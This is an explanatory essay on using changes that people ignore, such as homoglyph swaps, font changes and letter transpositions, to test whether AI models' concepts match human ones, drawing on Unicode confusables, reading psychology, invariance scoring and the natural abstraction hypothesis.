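# Using human-invariant perturbations to test whether model concepts match human concepts

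## What people ignore when they read, and what a model receives

A human-invariant perturbation is a change to a stimulus that doesn't change people's answer on a stated task. For example, readers will follow the same story if a publisher resets a novel in another typeface or swaps British spellings for American ones. Researchers can make the same kinds of change to the text or images that go into an AI model and check for invariance, meaning that the model's output or internal state stays the same. They hope this tests whether the model's concepts match human ones. If a model sorts letters, words and things the way people do, it should also be unaffected by changes that make no difference to people.

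The difficulty is that a person and a model given the same word do not start from the same thing.

### One word in three systems

On a page, the word "hardware" is a row of eight shapes, or glyphs, and a literate person reads the word from them.

A computer represents a word as a row of numbers. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a paper on how emojis and look-alike letters distort linguists' text collections, describes how these numbers become visible text. The computer stores bits, and an encoding maps each string of bits to a code point, a number in a worldwide register. The code point stands for an abstract character, and a font supplies the glyph that appears on the screen. The first a in "hardware" has the code point U+0061 and takes up one byte, while the Cyrillic а has the code point U+0430 and takes up two. Replacing the first Latin a with the Cyrillic one gives "hаrdware",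 which most people will read without noticing the change.

Most language models do not receive these codes directly. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into units called tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens by merging byte sequences that often occur together in a large sample of text, so a common word like "hardware" typically gets its own token. The version with the Cyrillic letter is very rare, so the tokeniser splits it into several tokens, perhaps "h", "а", "rd" and "ware" (the exact split varies between tokenisers). The model receives each token as an ID number, which doesn't encode the shapes of letters, so a text-only model can learn that the two a's look alike only from what people have written about them and how they use them.

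*Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026), a study of Cyrillic text in AI systems, shows how closely the way tokenisers split text follows the script most used on the web. Rewriting Ukrainian in Latin letters raised the number of tokens on five of six modern tokenisers, by 9.5% to 19% on Llama 4's. This happened because those tokenisers had learned efficient chunks from Ukrainian web pages, which are mostly in Cyrillic. Serbian web pages are mostly in Latin letters, and Serbian text took fewer tokens in Latin than in Cyrillic.

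An image model receives a grid of pixel values. If the font uses the same outline for Latin a and Cyrillic а, the two pictures of the word can be identical or nearly so. The blogger paultendo reports in *RaySpace* that the two letters share identical outlines in most sans-serif fonts, yet the pair scored only 0.41 on a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. The post attributes this to small rendering differences, such as the smoothing of edges. The low score therefore reflects the measure more than the letters, but it also shows that images that look the same to a reader can have different pixels. Some fonts also lack a Cyrillic а, so the computer borrows one from another font, and a reader may notice the mismatch.

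| Change to "hardware" | Reader asked to name the word | Text model receives | Image model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Latin a becomes Cyrillic а | Sees no difference | One different code, different tokens | The same pixels, or nearly |
| The font changes | Sees it and disregards it | Exactly the same input | Different pixels throughout the word |
| Two letters trade places ("hadrware") | Sees it and reads on, a little slower | The same codes in another order, different tokens | Different pixels in part of the word |

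Replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а changes a text model's input but not what a reader sees, and changing the font does nearly the opposite. If a text model gives the same answer after a font change, this isn't evidence that it ignores fonts as people do, because its input didn't change. The same is true of an image model when the Cyrillic а is drawn identically to the Latin letter.

### Characters, glyphs and the list of look-alikes

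The gap between shape and code is deliberate. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the design chapter of the Unicode standard for digital text, distinguishes characters, which are abstract units of writing, from glyphs, which are the shapes that fonts give them. The standard covers only characters. One character can have many glyphs. The Cyrillic п, for example, has different customary italic forms in Russia and Serbia. Letters from different scripts get different characters even when they match in appearance, pronunciation and meaning, so Latin a and Cyrillic а are two characters. The Unicode Consortium published version 18.0 of the standard in September as *The Unicode® Standard* (2026). This version was to bring the total to 172,848 characters, according to *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026).

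With that many characters, some inevitably look the same or nearly the same despite having different codes. These are called confusable characters, or homoglyphs. A fraudster can use them to register a web address that reads "paypal" but contains a Cyrillic а. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) therefore gives a procedure for detecting them. A data file assigns confusable characters a prototype, which for Cyrillic а is Latin a. Software splits accented letters into their parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype and splits again. The result is the string's "skeleton". Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are equal, as they are for both versions of "hardware".

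paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, put the size of the file at about 6,565 characters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, sorted its copy of the data into 2,245 classes of look-alikes, with 36,066 possible swaps between scripts. These counts will move, since Constable announced significant revisions to the file for version 18.0.

This file was compiled to catch spoofs, so it includes some changes that people would notice. The Unicode Consortium concedes that the method may be "overly inclusive", because if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X counts as confusable with Z. The procedure also equates the digit 1 with a small L, and œ with "oe", pairs that readers tell apart in many fonts. Because the file matches characters by appearance, it has paired the old long s (ſ) with f rather than with s, the letter it represents.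 Anyone who uses the list to test concepts should show the pairs to readers first. Even then, a program could become invariant to the Cyrillic а by converting its input to skeletons, without having any concepts.

Confusable characters also appear by accident. Uzbek documents mix Cyrillic and Latin, sometimes within one sentence, and text-recognition software has to infer each character's code from its shape in a scan. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, classified 359 such errors by hand. In 184 of them a single character had the wrong code, and in 32 a whole word was encoded in the other alphabet. The page still looks correct to a reader, but searches on it fail.

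### What every A has in common

Unicode settles by decree which code belongs to which letter. It leaves open what makes a shape on paper an A in the first place, and that question has been around in artificial intelligence for decades. Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, was replying to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program Metafont draws letters from adjustable parameters such as the width of a serif. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, imagined a grid with a typeface in each row and a letter in each column, and asked of the columns: "What do all the items in any column have in common?" (The matching question about the rows concerns style: what makes all the letters of one typeface belong together?)

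Capital A's don't all share a shape, as Hofstadter showed by printing 56 of them from commercial typefaces. Not every A is open at the bottom and closed at the top. Some break one of these rules, and the A of a typeface named Stop seems to break both. Some A's have no crossbar and some have two. Hofstadter suggested that a letter consists of roles, such as "crossbar", and that a stroke fills a role by scoring well enough on a set of tests, not all of which it has to pass. A small change can also turn one letter into another. If the post of a T pokes even slightly through its crossbar, the T becomes a t. Yet people still read a wildly ornate A as an A, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether they will ignore it.

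Hofstadter went further and claimed that no finite recipe could generate every possible A and nothing but A's. He compared this to Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some mathematical truths unproved, but he called the claim a metaphor, not a provable fact. If the claim holds, nobody can list every typeface that people can read. A test can only sample them, and a model that does well on the sample may still fail on a new typeface. The claim applies to people as much as machines, so it gives no reason to think that a model must fall short of a human reader.

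The journal *Visible Language* reprinted the article in April 2026. An accompanying editorial, *Why Meta-Font struck a nerve* (Zender, 2026), recommends it to designers "facing an AI world".

### Three grades of ignoring

"People ignore it" covers three rather different situations.

Readers cannot see some changes. When a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin a in a font where the two letters look the same, a reader will insist that the original and altered words are the same, even after a careful look.

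Readers can see other changes but disregard them. They may notice that one "hardware" is in italics and another isn't, or that "colour" has a letter that "color" lacks, and still identify each pair as the same word. Treating visible information as irrelevant is much closer to what people usually mean by having a concept. Some of these changes also reach a text model, including regional spelling and the ornamental alphabets popular on social media, which look like fonts but have their own character codes. In Di Cristofaro's example, a double-struck capital A takes four bytes, while the ordinary A takes one. In a short sentence containing emojis and the word "love" in such look-alike letters, a person counts eight words, but three standard tools for linguists counted nine, thirteen and thirteen.

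Other changes slow readers down. Most readers can still recover "hardware" from "hadrware", but it takes them longer, and they fail if the letters are shuffled enough. Mild shuffling counts as human-invariant if the experimenter records only readers' answers, but not if the experimenter also records how long they take.

### It depends on the reader and the task

The set of human-invariant perturbations is defined only relative to a task. A proofreader looks for errors like "hadrware", but the same person may not notice them when reading for pleasure. Similarly, a change of font is irrelevant when the task is to identify a word, but not when it is to identify the typeface. Ordinary software draws the same distinction. The Unicode Consortium points out that "A" and "a" are usually different units for a program that displays English and generally the same unit for one that searches it.

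Readers also differ in which changes they ignore. In Persian, one sequence of six letters means "names of", but adding an invisible character that stops two of the letters from joining changes the meaning to "a letter" (correspondence). The Unicode Consortium uses this example to argue against banning such characters outright. A Persian reader sees two different words, while someone who doesn't know the script might well see the same word with slightly uneven spacing. The skeleton procedure also ignores the difference, since it deletes the invisible character and classifies the pair as confusable.

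### The proposal and the work behind it

The proposed test starts with a task, such as naming a word. Researchers use people's answers to find which changes to the input don't affect them, then make those changes to a model's input and check whether its answers, or the internal activity behind them, also stay the same. They also make changes that people do respond to, such as replacing "hardware" with "hardwire", and check that the model responds too, because a model that ignored every change would pass the first half of the test. The proposal draws on three lines of research that set out to answer different questions.

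Robustness research is the most practical of them. Engineers want to know whether a model that does well on clean test questions also does well on the messy text people type. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that offers 68 alterations in 11 families, from doubled spaces and typos to homoglyphs. Nearly all of them should change the tokens but leave the meaning intact. An AI model, Llama 3.3, judged whether the meaning survived. It accepted every formatting change but gave low marks to the character-level family, which includes homoglyphs, even though Tran expects a reader to recover the same meaning. Using a model as the judge is a tolerable shortcut for engineers, but it makes a comparison with human concepts circular, because people's judgement was supposed to set the standard.

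Psychologists have long studied how a reader gets from marks on a page to a word. A central idea is the abstract letter identity, a representation of a letter that is the same across font, size and case. This turns Hofstadter's column into a claim about the mind. One of the main tools is masked priming, in which the experimenter shows a string too briefly for anyone to notice and measures whether it speeds the response to a following word. Such methods can pick up differences that don't show in a reader's answer, including the added difficulty of reading jumbled letters. But psychologists built them to study human readers, and a text model has no vision, so it can't be shown a word briefly.

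The remaining line of work concerns why a model should share human concepts. One answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds will converge on the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. If so, a capable model ought to have something close to the human concept of physical hardware, and a stray Cyrillic letter in the word "hardware" should not disturb it for long. It is less clear what the hypothesis predicts about the letter "a", because people invented the alphabet, and a mind that learned about the world without seeing their writing would have no reason to arrive at it.

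## What agreement between people and models would show

One of the main uses of a concept is to sort things. Anyone with the concept of the letter A can divide marks on paper into those that are A's and those that aren't, and a change that people ignore leaves a mark in the same class. If a model ignores the same changes as people and no others, it divides the marks as they do.

For a task such as naming a word, let h(x) be the answer that most people give to an input x, and let m(x) be the model's answer. A change turns x into x′. Let H be the set of changes that keep people's answer the same, so that h(x′) = h(x), and let M be the set that keep the model's answer the same, so that m(x′) = m(x). If H and M match across every possible pair of inputs, people and the model sort the inputs into the same classes.

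The definition relies on people's answers to the task, not on whether two things look alike to them. Looking alike doesn't divide inputs into classes, because small differences add up. A reader may be unable to tell each letter in a long row from the next and still see that the first is an a and the last an o. People's answers avoid this problem because if x and x′ get the same name, and x′ and x″ do too, then so do x and x″.

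Some changes make an input unrecognisable to people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem in a study of image classifiers, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They put such inputs in a "garbage class" and didn't count them as changes of identity. They counted a picture's identity as changed only if more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new label. Tests on text need a similar rule, which can be based on legibility ratings.

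| | Model gives the same answer | Model gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| People give the same answer | Both ignore the change: "jugde" is still "judge" | Only people ignore it: after one Cyrillic а, the model no longer recognises "hardware" |
| People give a different answer | Only the model ignores it: "form" and "from" count as one word | Neither ignores it: "form" has become "from" |

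Tramèr and colleagues formally define both kinds of mismatch. In the first, a small change that should not affect the true label changes the model's answer. The second, called excessive invariance, occurs when a small change alters the label people assign but not the model's answer. For example, some classifiers still labeled a handwritten 3 as a 3 after a change of 20 pixels had turned it into a 5.

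People and the model may have different concepts even when they both ignore a change or both respond to it. A model that identified every version of "hardware" as "software" would ignore the same changes as people but still have the wrong word, so the test should use only words that the model identifies correctly before they are changed. When both respond to a change, they may respond differently, as when people read the changed word as "from" and the model reads it as "farm".

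### Why the changes people ignore are not enough

If we test a model only with changes that don't affect what people read, a program that ignores every change will pass. The test also needs changes that do affect what people read. Both kinds should be about the same size, or a model could pass by ignoring small edits and responding to big ones. For example, swapping two neighbouring letters turns FORM into FROM, a different word, but people still read JUGDE as JUDGE.

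English has many such pairs. *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* (Adelman and Trifonova, 2026), a study of how readers handle repeated letters, lists real words that differ by one small edit, and the altering examples below come from it. The preserving examples are strings that psychologists have used in masked priming. Both that study and *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*, another study of readers, review masked priming.

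| Edit | Readers should recover the word | The result is another word |
|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring letters | JUDGE → JUGDE | TRAILED → TRIALED |
| Replace one letter | OBJECT → OBIECT | PARKING → PACKING |
| Insert a new letter | DESIGN → DESRIGN | CAPER → CAMPER |
| Double a letter | JUSTICE → JUSSTICE | TAPED → TAPPED |
| Delete a repeated letter | BALANCE → BALNCE | MEDITATE → MEDIATE |

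The match isn't perfect. All the preserving edits here produce non-words and all the altering ones produce words, so a spelling checker could tell them apart. Using sentences helps, because a swap that alters a word shown alone can leave a sentence's meaning intact. For example, most people will understand "from" in "a letter form my sister". The altering edits need human ratings too. Adelman and Trifonova note that people identify words with close anagrams relatively slowly and inaccurately, so some readers may miss the change from TRAILED to TRIALED.

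No simple measure of a perturbation's size can replace human raters. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Researchers can score a model by taking the percentage of preserving changes it labels "same" and subtracting the percentage of altering changes it labels "same". Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests with an equivalent difference. The maximum score is 100 points, and a model that labels both kinds of change "same" equally often scores 0.

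In an invented example, model A labels 98% of preserving changes and 95% of altering ones "same", while model B does so for 80% and 10%. A looks much better on the preserving changes alone, but its score (the first rate minus the second) is 3 points and B's is 70. With 200 changes of each kind, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points for A and 7 for B, so A's score would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

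The score has a weakness too, because it mixes how well a model tells the two kinds of change apart with how readily it says "same". Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory. They assume that every change produces an impression of difference, stronger for some changes than others, and that the answer is "same" whenever the impression falls below a threshold called the criterion. The measure of discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of change, in standard deviations. For B this is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For A it is about 0.4. A model C that discriminated as well as B but was less ready to say "different" might say "same" for 99.9% of preserving changes and 83% of altering ones. Its d′ would also be about 2.1, but its score would be only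 17 points.

The criterion can shift with the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models judge texts, found that attempts to bias the models' responses mainly moved the criterion, which depended on the model and the prompt together. One attempt was to tell the model how common a class of text was. Rewording that statement roughly halved its effect on the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Researchers who ask a model "same or different?" should therefore try several wordings and report d′ as well as the score.

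High invariance has misled the builder of a working system. *Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026) describes a neural network that matches spellings of place names across 36 writing systems. The first version accepted 83.7% of genuine variants but also 70.5% of random anagrams, for a score of 13 points. Gadd had trained it to tolerate typos such as "Lodnon", but nothing in the training showed that reordering letters can destroy a name. Gadd then added anagrams as examples of non-matches, using only those in which at least half the letters had moved so that they wouldn't conflict with the typos. The retrained network accepted 85.0% of genuine variants, 5.0% of anagrams and 98.4% of single-swap typos. The rate for genuine variants barely changed, so a test on those alone would have missed both the original fault and the improvement.

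*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts the two-sided test to models that score how well a caption fits an image instead of giving an answer. One measure is the average change in score after a paraphrase, which should be small. Another is the average drop in score after an edit that makes the caption false by changing an object, a colour or a number. A model that gave every caption the same score would do perfectly on the paraphrases, but its score would not drop when a caption was made false.

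When researchers think up altering changes to test a model, they can only sample those it wrongly ignores. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) instead generate images that a network represents almost identically to a target image. They then measure the share that people also find closer to the target than to the image the search started from. This estimates how much of M, the set of changes the model ignores, lies inside H, the set people ignore.

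### Passing with a lookup table

If a model does well on look-alike characters, controls included, a sceptic can reply that a program could do as well by comparing skeletons, using the Unicode Consortium's file as a lookup table. Such a program would treat "hаrdware" as "hardware" and "hardwire" as a different word, without any concept of hardware. (*Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating automatic transcription, mentions a second Unicode list, of characters that are often identical in typefaces with a harmonised design.)

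The philosopher Ned Block made a well-known earlier version of this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information internally. The usual example is a machine that has memorised all its answers. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a post on a Harvard blog, replies that physical limits on how much information space and time can hold and carry would prevent such a machine from sustaining a serious conversation for more than a few seconds.

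That reply works for open conversation but fails for look-alike characters, because a table for those needs only a few thousand entries. Using longer or newer texts doesn't help either, since the program works one character at a time and can handle any text.

A better defence is to hold back whole kinds of change. Researchers could let developers see the look-alikes but save jumbled letters, regional spellings and abbreviations for the final test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar distinction in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They argue that a program relying on a table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't apply the table to new cases, but that a program with a general method could be, even if people add differently.

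A test that uses only new characters of a familiar kind is too easy. In *Pixel-KWS*, Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026) built a system that receives each character of a typed keyword as a small picture and decides whether a recording contains that keyword. Without a table of look-alikes, the system gave unfamiliar look-alikes internal codes close to those of the letters they imitate. Their average similarity was 0.785, compared with roughly zero between different Latin letters. Replacing letters with look-alikes added 2.2 percentage points to the system's error rate on the easier of two test sets. Replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t", added 8.9 points, although it affected fewer characters.

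The system has also learned only to match writing to sound, so even perfect results wouldn't show that it represents what words mean. To test for meaning, researchers can ask a model what a "hаrdware shop" sells, since people who read that phrase expect to find hammers there. A lookup table alone couldn't answer, but a language model that receives its input through a lookup table might well be able to. The table would be no reason to doubt the model's answer, because the table handles the letters and the model handles the meaning.

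### When the input hides the resemblance

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model's concept differs from ours when the model only lacked information people had. A text model receives different codes for the Cyrillic а and the Latin a, and no image of either, so its errors on "hаrdware" spelled with the Cyrillic letter may have nothing to do with its concept of hardware.

Arigala and colleagues measured how much the input format can matter. They trained two versions of their keyword system that differ only in the first stage of processing the typed keyword. One looks up each character by its code, and the other receives the picture. On ordinary text, their error rates were nearly identical, at 9.55% and 9.57% on the harder test set, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers replaced about two thirds of all characters with look-alikes, the error rate rose to 40.9% with codes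 and 20.8% with pictures. On the easier set, the rates rose from about 0.4% to 25.7% with codes and 2.7% with pictures. Since the rest of the design was the same, most of the increase in the first version's error rate came from its input format.

A software bug accidentally demonstrated the same thing. A project on London's customs accounts of 1380 to 1560 reused the first version of Gadd's network to compare personal names, but the project's software converted letters to the wrong codes, so the network received "william" as a string of Telugu characters. Nobody noticed for three months. Meanwhile, the project's own program for pairing surnames had learned to give the network's output almost no weight. After the correction, that output became the most heavily weighted of twelve features, although the network hadn't changed.

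Some tests deliberately use characters that models cannot recognise. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) aimed to create questions that people could read easily and language models could not. The researchers asked models to identify look-alike characters, including several for the digit 7, and kept the ones that the models failed to recognise. If a model then gets a question wrong, it may not know that the symbol is a 7, so the error is weak evidence about its grasp of computer science.

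Researchers can supply the missing information and test again, either by adding a note that the odd symbol stands for 7 or by showing the question as an image to a vision-language model. If the errors disappear, the original input caused them. A difference in concepts becomes more likely if the errors persist, but the model may also be bad at applying notes or reading images, so researchers should also test unaltered questions in the same formats. Changing the symbol back to an ordinary 7 before testing would not work, because it removes the change being tested.

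The way a test is given can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that when a model can't answer in the required format, the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations may still reveal the ability.

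Shape is part of a reader's concept of the letter a, so a model that needs a note to connect Cyrillic а with Latin a doesn't fully share that concept, even if the note lets it show that it understands the words.

### Letters, words and fairness

Agreement about letters supports modest conclusions. If a model and people agree across fonts and look-alikes, and both distinguish O from Q, they probably sort letters similarly and will keep agreeing in similar typefaces.

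For words, the preserving changes are misspellings and regional spellings, and the altering changes produce similarly spelled words such as "hardwire". Agreement between people and the model on these changes suggests that the model will read a badly typed email as the same message people do. It doesn't establish that the model understands the message, since a reader can recognise a word without knowing what it means, as children do when they read aloud.

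Testing whether a model shares a concept such as fairness requires changing the situations it judges, because replacing letters in the word "fair" with Cyrillic lookalikes cannot show whether it sorts situations as people do. Suppose two people do the same job and one is paid twice as much. Most people would call this unfair, and would still do so if the names or the currency were different. Many would change their minds if they learned that the better-paid worker had worked twice the hours. A model that followed both patterns across many such cases would be sorting them much as people do.

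People also disagree about fairness, so there is no single H. Some think pay should reflect need, others seniority or results. Asking people and the model for definitions wouldn't be enough. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), a study of how far people share the meanings of concepts, found only a loose link between what a concept means to someone and which examples that person finds typical. The study's measure predicted people's choices better than chance, but much less well than the participants' own consistency would allow.

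Researchers could keep only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, or check whether the model differs from individual people more than they differ from each other. The first option gives a cleaner test, but it drops the disputed cases, where a model's concept of fairness would matter most.

People also use concepts for inference, memory, learning and decision-making, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) notes. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor into four tests. They used 18 invented classes of image with names like "dax" and "blick", each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline. A network had to sort images correctly when they differed in one feature, represent a feature in the same way wherever it occurred, keep its other features intact when the researchers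 deleted one, and change its answers in the expected way after the deletion. The networks did well on the first three tests and fell short on the last, though the researchers' method of deletion was limited and a better one might give a different result. A model could therefore sort unfair cases correctly without that judgement affecting what it does, so a test for fairness should also include a task in which the model divides money.

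### A complete test

In a full test, researchers would first show readers original texts, versions edited to preserve the concept, and versions edited to change it, in mixed order and without revealing which were edited. They would then keep the edits that drew a clear answer from readers.

Language models make poor stand-ins for human readers. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which tests methods for detecting concepts inside models, used two language models to check its edits. One accepted 88% to 97% of the edits meant to change nothing of interest, and the other accepted 44% to 72%. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters will also disagree about some edits, but measuring that disagreement is part of the test.

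Each change that leaves people's judgment the same needs to be paired with a change of the same kind and size that alters it, and the test set needs many kinds of change. Tran found that a doubled space, a typo or a word mistaken for another could each turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. The doubled space lengthened the token sequence and the mistaken word did not, so a test that uses only one kind of change could easily miss a weakness to another.

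Each item would go to the model as plain text, as text with a letter mapping and, where possible, as an image. The behavioural tasks would include naming the word, judging "same or different" and answering questions about meaning. People and models should get equivalent instructions and practice. Researchers should also settle the scoring rule before they see any results, because human bias can affect how they interpret such comparisons, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows in a case study.

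Measurements of internal activity need the same controls. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that paraphrases sometimes moved a model's internal state more than edits that changed the meaning, so the raw size of an internal shift is a poor guide to meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) used pairs with more closely matched wording, such as changing "hunting" to "sleeping" in a description of domestic cats' behaviour, so that similar wording wouldn't reveal whether the meaning had stayed the same. Across 210 pairs pooled from three sets of edits, its internal measure still responded more to changes of meaning than to paraphrases.

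Researchers often adjust a model's internal measurements to fit human answers before comparing the two, which can hide real differences. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They used each fitted model to generate artificial judgements, then checked whether the analysis could identify which model had produced them. Even with millions of judgements, it identified the right model less than 80% of the time. Fitting had raised the models' apparent agreement with people but made the models harder to tell apart. A complete test should therefore report agreement measured before fitting, and researchers should first try the analysis on artificial answers from a known model.

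## Theories that predict shared concepts, and measurements of convergence

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect people and AI models to sort the world in similar ways, even though they differ in what they are made of, how they learn and what they receive as input.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that drops most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps to predict its effects elsewhere. An astronomer can treat a star as a point with a mass, because the churning of its gas makes almost no difference to its planets' orbits. The same summary works for a comet discovered later, so it doesn't depend much on what the astronomer originally wanted to know.

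The hypothesis combines three claims. First, the world abstracts well, meaning that the information about a thing that matters far away from it is usually tiny compared with its full description. Second, people's everyday concepts, such as "tree", are summaries of that information. Third, other minds that learn to predict the same world will converge on the same summaries.

Some of these claims may be true while others are false. Even if the world abstracts well, people may use only some of the good summaries, and nobody would have noticed any that people can't form. A weaker version of the convergence claim is that there is a fairly small set of useful concepts, and that a capable model will have ours among its own, even if it relies more on others.

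If the hypothesis is right, it explains why human-invariant perturbations should work as a test. Changing the discarded detail doesn't change the summary, so two minds with the same summary will ignore the same changes. For example, the lettering on a hardware shop's sign has very little to do with what the shop sells, so both minds should ignore a change in the lettering.

Language models complicate this because their agreement with people has a second explanation. Developers train these models to predict human writing, and the concepts people write with are likely to be the best ones for predicting it. Similarly, biologists learn what honeybees' dances mean by watching them, but this doesn't show that every mind would arrive at the same concepts without watching bees. So agreement between a language model and its readers is only modest evidence that the world itself leads learners to the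 concepts they share. The cause matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the concepts match, although a match learned from human text may not extend to situations people haven't written about.

### When one mind's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when two agents' concepts are guaranteed to match. The agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or the weather on two days. Each agent explains the observables with a hidden variable, called a latent, which stands for a concept.

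Alice and Bob must agree on the observables: they assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They may explain those probabilities in completely different ways, but each agent's latent L has to satisfy a condition called mediation. Once L is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning she could work out its value from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Temperature is the standard example. Alice can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once she knows the temperature, observing the molecules in one chunk gives her almost no information about the molecules in a distant one.

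If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. To prove the exact case, we first fix a value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so Alice's latent computed from X₁ is independent of Alice's latent computed from X₂. But by redundancy these two results are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

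No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known, it trivially gives no further information about X₂. He can also use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob picks, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately, with the errors measured in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether each batch has more heads or tails. The two majorities nearly always match, and knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

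Bob's freedom to choose his latent also limits what we can learn about real minds from the result. If his latent is a full record of X₁, Alice's concept is a function of it, but Bob needn't have anything we would call a concept. To get from translation to convergence, Wentworth and Lorell add an informal argument. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system with limited capacity to pass information along should tend to use it. They expect this to happen often, but they don't prove it.

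### The word and the typeface

The conditions fit reading words rather well. Suppose someone picks one of eight words at random and asks two people to write it down. Each independently chooses one of 16 styles, such as a font or a kind of handwriting. The word carries 3 bits of information and each style carries 4, so each copy carries 7 bits and the two copies together carry 11.

A reader can recover the word from either copy, so the word satisfies redundancy. Once the reader knows that the word is "hardware", the loops in one person's handwriting give no information about the font the other person chose, so the word also satisfies mediation. The word is therefore a natural latent, and any latent Bob uses to explain why the copies resemble each other must contain those 3 bits. If the writing is slightly sloppy and 2% of copies could equally well be either of two words, the uncertainty about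 the word averages 0.02 bits per copy, and Bob's latent still leaves at most 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the word.

So far, the theory has identified the same concept a reader would, the word, and treated style as variation that can be ignored. The result is different for two pages from a type catalogue, each filled with random words set in the same typeface. A typographer can identify the typeface from either page, and once the typeface is known, the letters on one page don't help predict those on the other. The typeface is therefore the natural latent, and the words are the leftover variation.

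| The two observables | What they share | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium | The temperature | The motion of each molecule |
| Two batches of 500 rolls of a loaded die | The die's bias, approximately | The luck of each roll |
| Copies of one word by different people | The word | The handwriting or font |
| Pages of random words in one typeface | The typeface | The words |

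(Two pages of an ordinary book also share a subject, an author and a language, so the typeface wouldn't account for everything they have in common. A natural latent for those pages, if one existed, would bundle all of this together.)

The same font is noise in one case and the concept in the other, depending only on which pieces of the world we compare. The two comparisons correspond to the columns and rows of Hofstadter's grid. The theory describes what a given set of observables share, but not how to choose the set. In a perturbation test, the choice depends on whether the task is to name the word or the typeface. Natural latents therefore can't replace people's answers as the standard for which changes a model should ignore. It is also fine for a model to keep track of fonts, as long as it keeps track of words too.

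### Different cameras

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the same observables. A reader and a text model share no observables when the word is "hаrdware" with a Cyrillic а, so the theorem doesn't predict how the model should treat it, and a model that mishandles the word doesn't refute the theorem.

The blog post *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a related argument against the hypothesis as a whole. It imagines two systems that explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. If only the first forms a concept of blue, most people would attribute this to the cameras and wouldn't count it against the hypothesis. The post argues that differences in environment, physical limits, selection pressures and goals could be used to excuse mismatched concepts in the same way.

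The post illustrates the role of goals with a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips the pixel beneath it. A player who scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half will find it useful to distinguish the halves. A player rewarded for a white rim and a black centre will instead distinguish the rim from the centre. The post concludes that if the hypothesis only covers minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

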